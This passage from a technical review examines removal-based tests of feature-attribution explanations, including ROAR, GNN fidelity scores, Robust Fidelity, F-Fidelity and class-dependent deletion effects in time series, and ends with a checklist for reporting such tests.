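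A bank might give applicants one point for each year in their current job and one for each year at their current address. One applicant has 10 years in her job, where the average is 9, and 6 years at her address, where the average is 2. An explanation with a baseline of zero ranks the job first (10 points against 6), but one that uses the averages as its baseline ranks the address first (4 points against 1).

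Now we test both rankings by removing the top feature.

| Ranking | Drop when the test uses zero | Drop when the test uses the average |
|---|---|---|
| Job first (built with zero) | 10 | 1 |
| Address first (built with the average) | 6 | 4 |

Both rankings describe the model correctly, but each scores better on the test that uses the same replacement it does. A third replacement wouldn't be neutral, because it would favour whichever ranking suited it. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) cite a related observation by Hsieh and colleagues that removal tests favour parts of the input far from the baseline. The same circularity helped the marginal ranking in the LendingClub experiment, and Di Mauro and colleagues measured it for graphs.

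The test also runs the model on the same kind of out-of-distribution inputs that the explanation method uses, so a drop may occur because the input is unusual.

### Training a new model after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this for image classifiers in 2018. Their method, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Explain the model's output for every image in the training and test data.
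2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this with larger shares, and with a random ranking for comparison.

The new model was trained on altered images, so these are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy drops further than under the random ranking, the removed pixels contained information that the model couldn't get from the remaining ones.

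But ROAR tests a different model from the one that scored the bank's applicants. In the loan table with two income columns, suppose the bank's model uses the income from the application form but not the income from the tax return. A correct explanation ranks the application form's income first. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model uses the tax return's income and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Amara and colleagues note that correlated edges in a graph can have the same effect. Accuracy stays the same until the last of these edges is removed, then drops suddenly.

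The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, credit this objection to Rong and colleagues. Suppose an explanation always marks a patch on the left for cats and on the right for dogs. After removal, the new model can tell cats from dogs by the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation seems to have missed the important features.

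ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because each explanation method needs its own newly trained models. Testing five methods at nine levels of removal takes 45 rounds of training.

### Time series and the predicted class

Baer and colleagues found that a deletion test can work for one class and fail for another, which they call a class-dependent effect. They suggest this happens because the classifier has learned to associate whatever replaces the deleted features with one of the classes.

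Suppose a classifier sorts engine recordings into "faulty" and "sound", and has learned that sound engines are quiet. Replacing values with zero makes any recording quieter. A faulty engine's recording soon changes class, but a sound engine's recording stays "sound" whichever values we remove, so even a perfect explanation would score near zero for sound engines.

The researchers trained two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public datasets. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. They explained up to 300 test series per class with occlusion and four gradient-based methods. They then removed up to half of each series, in steps of 2%, using six kinds of replacement:

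- zero
- the average of the preceding stretch
- random noise with the series' own mean and spread
- random values between the series' minimum and maximum
- the original value with its sign reversed
- the original value subtracted from the maximum.

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2.

To measure the effect, they subtracted a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the classes' average scores. If the classes are the same size, the result is the lower of the two class averages. The table gives the results for occlusion on InceptionTime, with zeros as the replacement values.

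| Dataset | Average score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

For FordA, these figures imply a score of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. The average of 0.205 describes neither.

Zeros and local averages often produced the highest average scores and some of the largest differences between classes. The decline was smaller for ElectricDevices, but its penalty averages the differences over 21 pairs of classes, which can hide one unusual class.

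The mix of classes in the test data can therefore determine how good an explanation method looks. In Wafer, 89% of the test series belong to one class, and the figures in the table imply scores of about 0.54 and 0.02 for the two classes. Testing all the series, rather than equal numbers from each class, would give an average of about 0.48 if the larger class had the higher score and 0.07 if it had the lower one.

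Such effects might also explain an older result that Baer and colleagues cite. Schlegel and Keim tried 16 replacements, and for most datasets none of them changed the class of more than 60% of the series.

The results for different constants partly support the proposed cause. Negative constants mostly led to negative scores after the penalty, while 0.5 often worked best for FordA and FordB, so the direction of the change matters. But Baer and colleagues didn't directly test what the networks had learned about each constant. The explanations could also be worse for one class, in which case their lower score would be correct.

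### Two scores for graphs

Researchers who test explanations of GNNs usually report two fidelity scores. Let G be the graph, E the part of it that the explanation selects, and P(c | …) the probability that the GNN gives to its original prediction c. Then

Fid⁺ = P(c | G) − P(c | G without E)

Fid⁻ = P(c | G) − P(c | E alone).

A good explanation should score high on Fid⁺, a deletion test, and near zero on Fid⁻, a retention test. Researchers average both scores over many graphs. Some versions count correct predictions instead of using probabilities.

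The same explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a GNN predicts with 95% confidence that a molecule with two nitro groups causes mutations, and either group alone is enough for that prediction.

| Explanation | Confidence without it | Confidence with it alone | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 94% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Both nitro groups | 20% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
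| The whole molecule | 10% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.00 |

An explanation with one group is nearly as good as an explanation with two when measured by Fid⁻, but almost worthless when measured by Fid⁺. *BAGEL* (2022) and similar benchmarks therefore report more than one measure, and *BAGEL* argues that no single measure of faithfulness suits every dataset and type of explanation.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines the two ideas. It gives an explanation a sufficiency score s, which is high if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and a necessity score n, which is high if changing the explanation alters the prediction. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2sn/(s + n), which is zero if either is zero. The paper proves that, for some tasks, the smallest subgraph that identifies the class gets an overall score of zero. One nitro group comes close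 to this case because it is sufficient but hardly necessary. Chemists who want the shortest reason need a different explanation from those who want every reason, and no single score can rank both explanations first.

### High scores for bad explanations

The whole molecule has the best scores in the table, although it explains nothing. Neither formula accounts for the size of the explanation, so a comparison is fair only if every method selects the same number of edges.

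A poor model can also produce good scores. If a GNN predicts "causes mutations" for every molecule with the same confidence, any subgraph has a Fid⁻ of zero. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) calls faithfulness measures unreliable for one GNN that tended to predict the most common class.

Amara and colleagues found that explanations designed to be wrong could score highly. They compared established methods with a random ranking, the dataset's official answer, and the reverse of that answer. On one artificial dataset, the random ranking came first in a retention test. On a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the reversed answer scored best by a wide margin.

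In MUTAG, a set of molecules, when given only the fragments that made a molecule toxic, the GNN classified them as non-toxic. Its internal representations of these fragments were also closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The test therefore gave correct explanations poor scores, probably because the GNN had not been trained on such small pieces on their own.

The choice between deleting edges and silencing them mattered too. It changed which three methods came first on every dataset but one.

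### Removing less at a time

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) keep the original GNN but usually remove fewer edges in each test. Robust Fidelity deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, rather than deleting the whole explanation. In the test that would normally keep only the explanation, it also keeps each of the other edges with probability α₂. It repeats each test many times and averages the outputs.

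These scores are the same as the ordinary ones when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. If α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph never changes, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, with 50 random draws.

They checked the scores on four datasets in which a known shape or group of atoms determines the class. Starting from the correct explanation, they made increasingly worse versions by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should fall as the number of wrong edges rises. The table shows how well the deletion scores ranked the explanations, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse.

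| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | −0.10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large, but for GIN on Tree-Grid both scores ranked the worst explanations first. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. Someone without the correct answers could not have noticed the failure from the scores alone.

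A gentle test can also remove too little to check an explanation. In MUTAG, the correct explanation is a nitro group with only two edges. If each edge is removed with probability 0.1, both remain in 81% of the draws, so most of the 50 draws don't test the explanation. If several parts of a graph would each be enough to produce the prediction, removing a tenth of the edges will rarely remove them all.

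### Preparing the model for the test

For F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues further train a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, up to a fixed share β. They then test each explanation on this copy, never removing more than that share. Since the random removals don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn the answer from which features are missing, and they can use the same copy to test every explanation method.

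To check the test, they took explanations from established methods and replaced more and more of each with random noise. A good test should rank the versions with less noise higher. In this table, 1 again means the correct order and −1 the reverse.

| Data and test | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), deletion | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
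| Boiler faults, retention | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Body movements, deletion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity's advantage is clearest on the photographs, but only in the deletion test and only for GradCAM, one of the two explanation methods. All four approaches got the retention test right. For an LSTM that classified film reviews, ordinary fidelity already ordered the explanations perfectly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it.

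The check assumes that the original explanation is better than noise. If GradCAM's heat maps for these photographs were no better than random ones, adding noise wouldn't make them worse, and there would be no correct order to recover.

F-Fidelity can also help choose how many features an explanation should include. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the deletion score rises until the explanation includes all of the most influential features, and eventually falls as it grows to include less influential ones. The assumptions include that the features are ranked correctly and fall into clear tiers of influence.

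The copy is still a different model from the one that made the original prediction, though it differs less than a model trained from scratch would. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this difference by training the language model RoBERTa with masked words from the start of fine-tuning, so the classifier people use is also the one being tested. This didn't reduce performance on any of 16 datasets.

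GInX-Eval adapts ROAR to graphs. Amara and colleagues remove the top 10% of an explanation's edges from all the graphs, train the GNN further on the reduced graphs and measure its accuracy. They do the same for 20%, 30% and so on. The score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges contained information the GNN needed.

In an artificial dataset where each graph contains either a "house" or a grid, removing irrelevant edges lowered the original GNN's accuracy when it should not have. After further training, it no longer did.

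Amara and colleagues also report that several methods, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, did no better than a random ranking. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient-based methods and occlusion on most datasets, which reverses the order they had found with ordinary fidelity. However, on all but one of the datasets with official answers, the random ranking lowered the accuracy about as much as the official answer did, so the test is weak evidence against the methods that did no better than random.

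The further training uses graphs altered according to each explanation, so the two objections to ROAR still apply. The GNN can learn from the pattern of missing edges, or switch to edges it didn't use before. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for occasional checks rather than routine use, because it takes a lot of computation.

### What if we plant the answer?

Artificial data seem to avoid this problem, because researchers know which features determine the class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used such data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* to find out whether the deletion test or the explanations caused the differences between classes.

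They generated series of 150 steps of random noise and added one pattern to each at a random position. The pattern was a shift in level, a pulse, a wave or a trend. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. ResNet and InceptionTime learned to tell the classes apart, nearly always with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers then scored explanations from occlusion, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients using the degradation score and a measure of how well the highest attributions matched the position of the pattern.

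The two scores usually favoured opposite classes. The match with the pattern was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. The following scores are for occlusion's explanations of ResNet on waves of different strength, with zeros used in the deletion test.

| Class | Match with the planted pattern | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|
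| 0 (weak wave) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 1 (strong wave) | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores was also low, from −0.18 to 0.29 across the datasets. So an explanation that did well in the deletion test was hardly more likely to mark the right place.

This doesn't show which score was wrong, because a network can solve the task without using the whole pattern. For example, it can detect a shift in level from the jump at either end, without using the flat stretch between them. An explanation that marks only the two jumps would then be correct but score low, because it misses most of the pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect it affected their results for level shifts.

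The same can happen with graphs. Suppose a GNN has to distinguish graphs containing a house (a square with a triangle on top) from graphs containing a grid. If triangles occur nowhere else, the GNN can classify the graphs by detecting a triangle. A faithful explanation of a GNN that does this would mark the triangle's three edges, which are half of the house's six. An explanation that marks the whole house would match the planted answer better, even though it describes the GNN less accurately.

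High accuracy reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes, an accurate model must use some part of it. To find out which part, researchers can change the parts separately, for example by removing the triangle's top but leaving the square. But the result again depends on how they make the change.

Testing with planted answers also made Robust Fidelity look more reliable than Baer and colleagues' results would suggest for deletion tests in general. Zheng and colleagues tested it on damaged copies of the correct answer, whereas Baer and colleagues tested explanations from real methods. A score can detect random damage and still fail to show which of two methods is better when both make systematic errors.

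### What a test report has to state

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives most of the details a reader needs to interpret its removal test on graphs. The test replaces the attributes of selected nodes with those of other nodes in the same graph, leaves the edges in place and averages the output over ten random draws. The paper compares all methods at the same explanation size and reports both deletion and retention. It also warns that unfamiliar graphs may affect the scores, and uses the scores only to compare methods under the same conditions.

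More generally, someone who reports a removal test should state:

- Which model produced the scores. If it was a retrained or further trained copy, readers need its accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs.
- What replaced the removed features, and which of the explanation methods used the same replacement. Results with a second replacement show whether the order of the methods depends on this choice.
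- How many features the test removed or kept. This number should be the same for every method.
- How a random ranking and, if there is one, the known answer performed. If the test can't separate these two, it can't say much about the methods either.
- The scores for each class, with the number of inputs in each.
- How many random draws and training runs went into each score, and how much the results varied.
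- For planted answers, what evidence there is that the model uses the planted feature, and whether it uses all of it.
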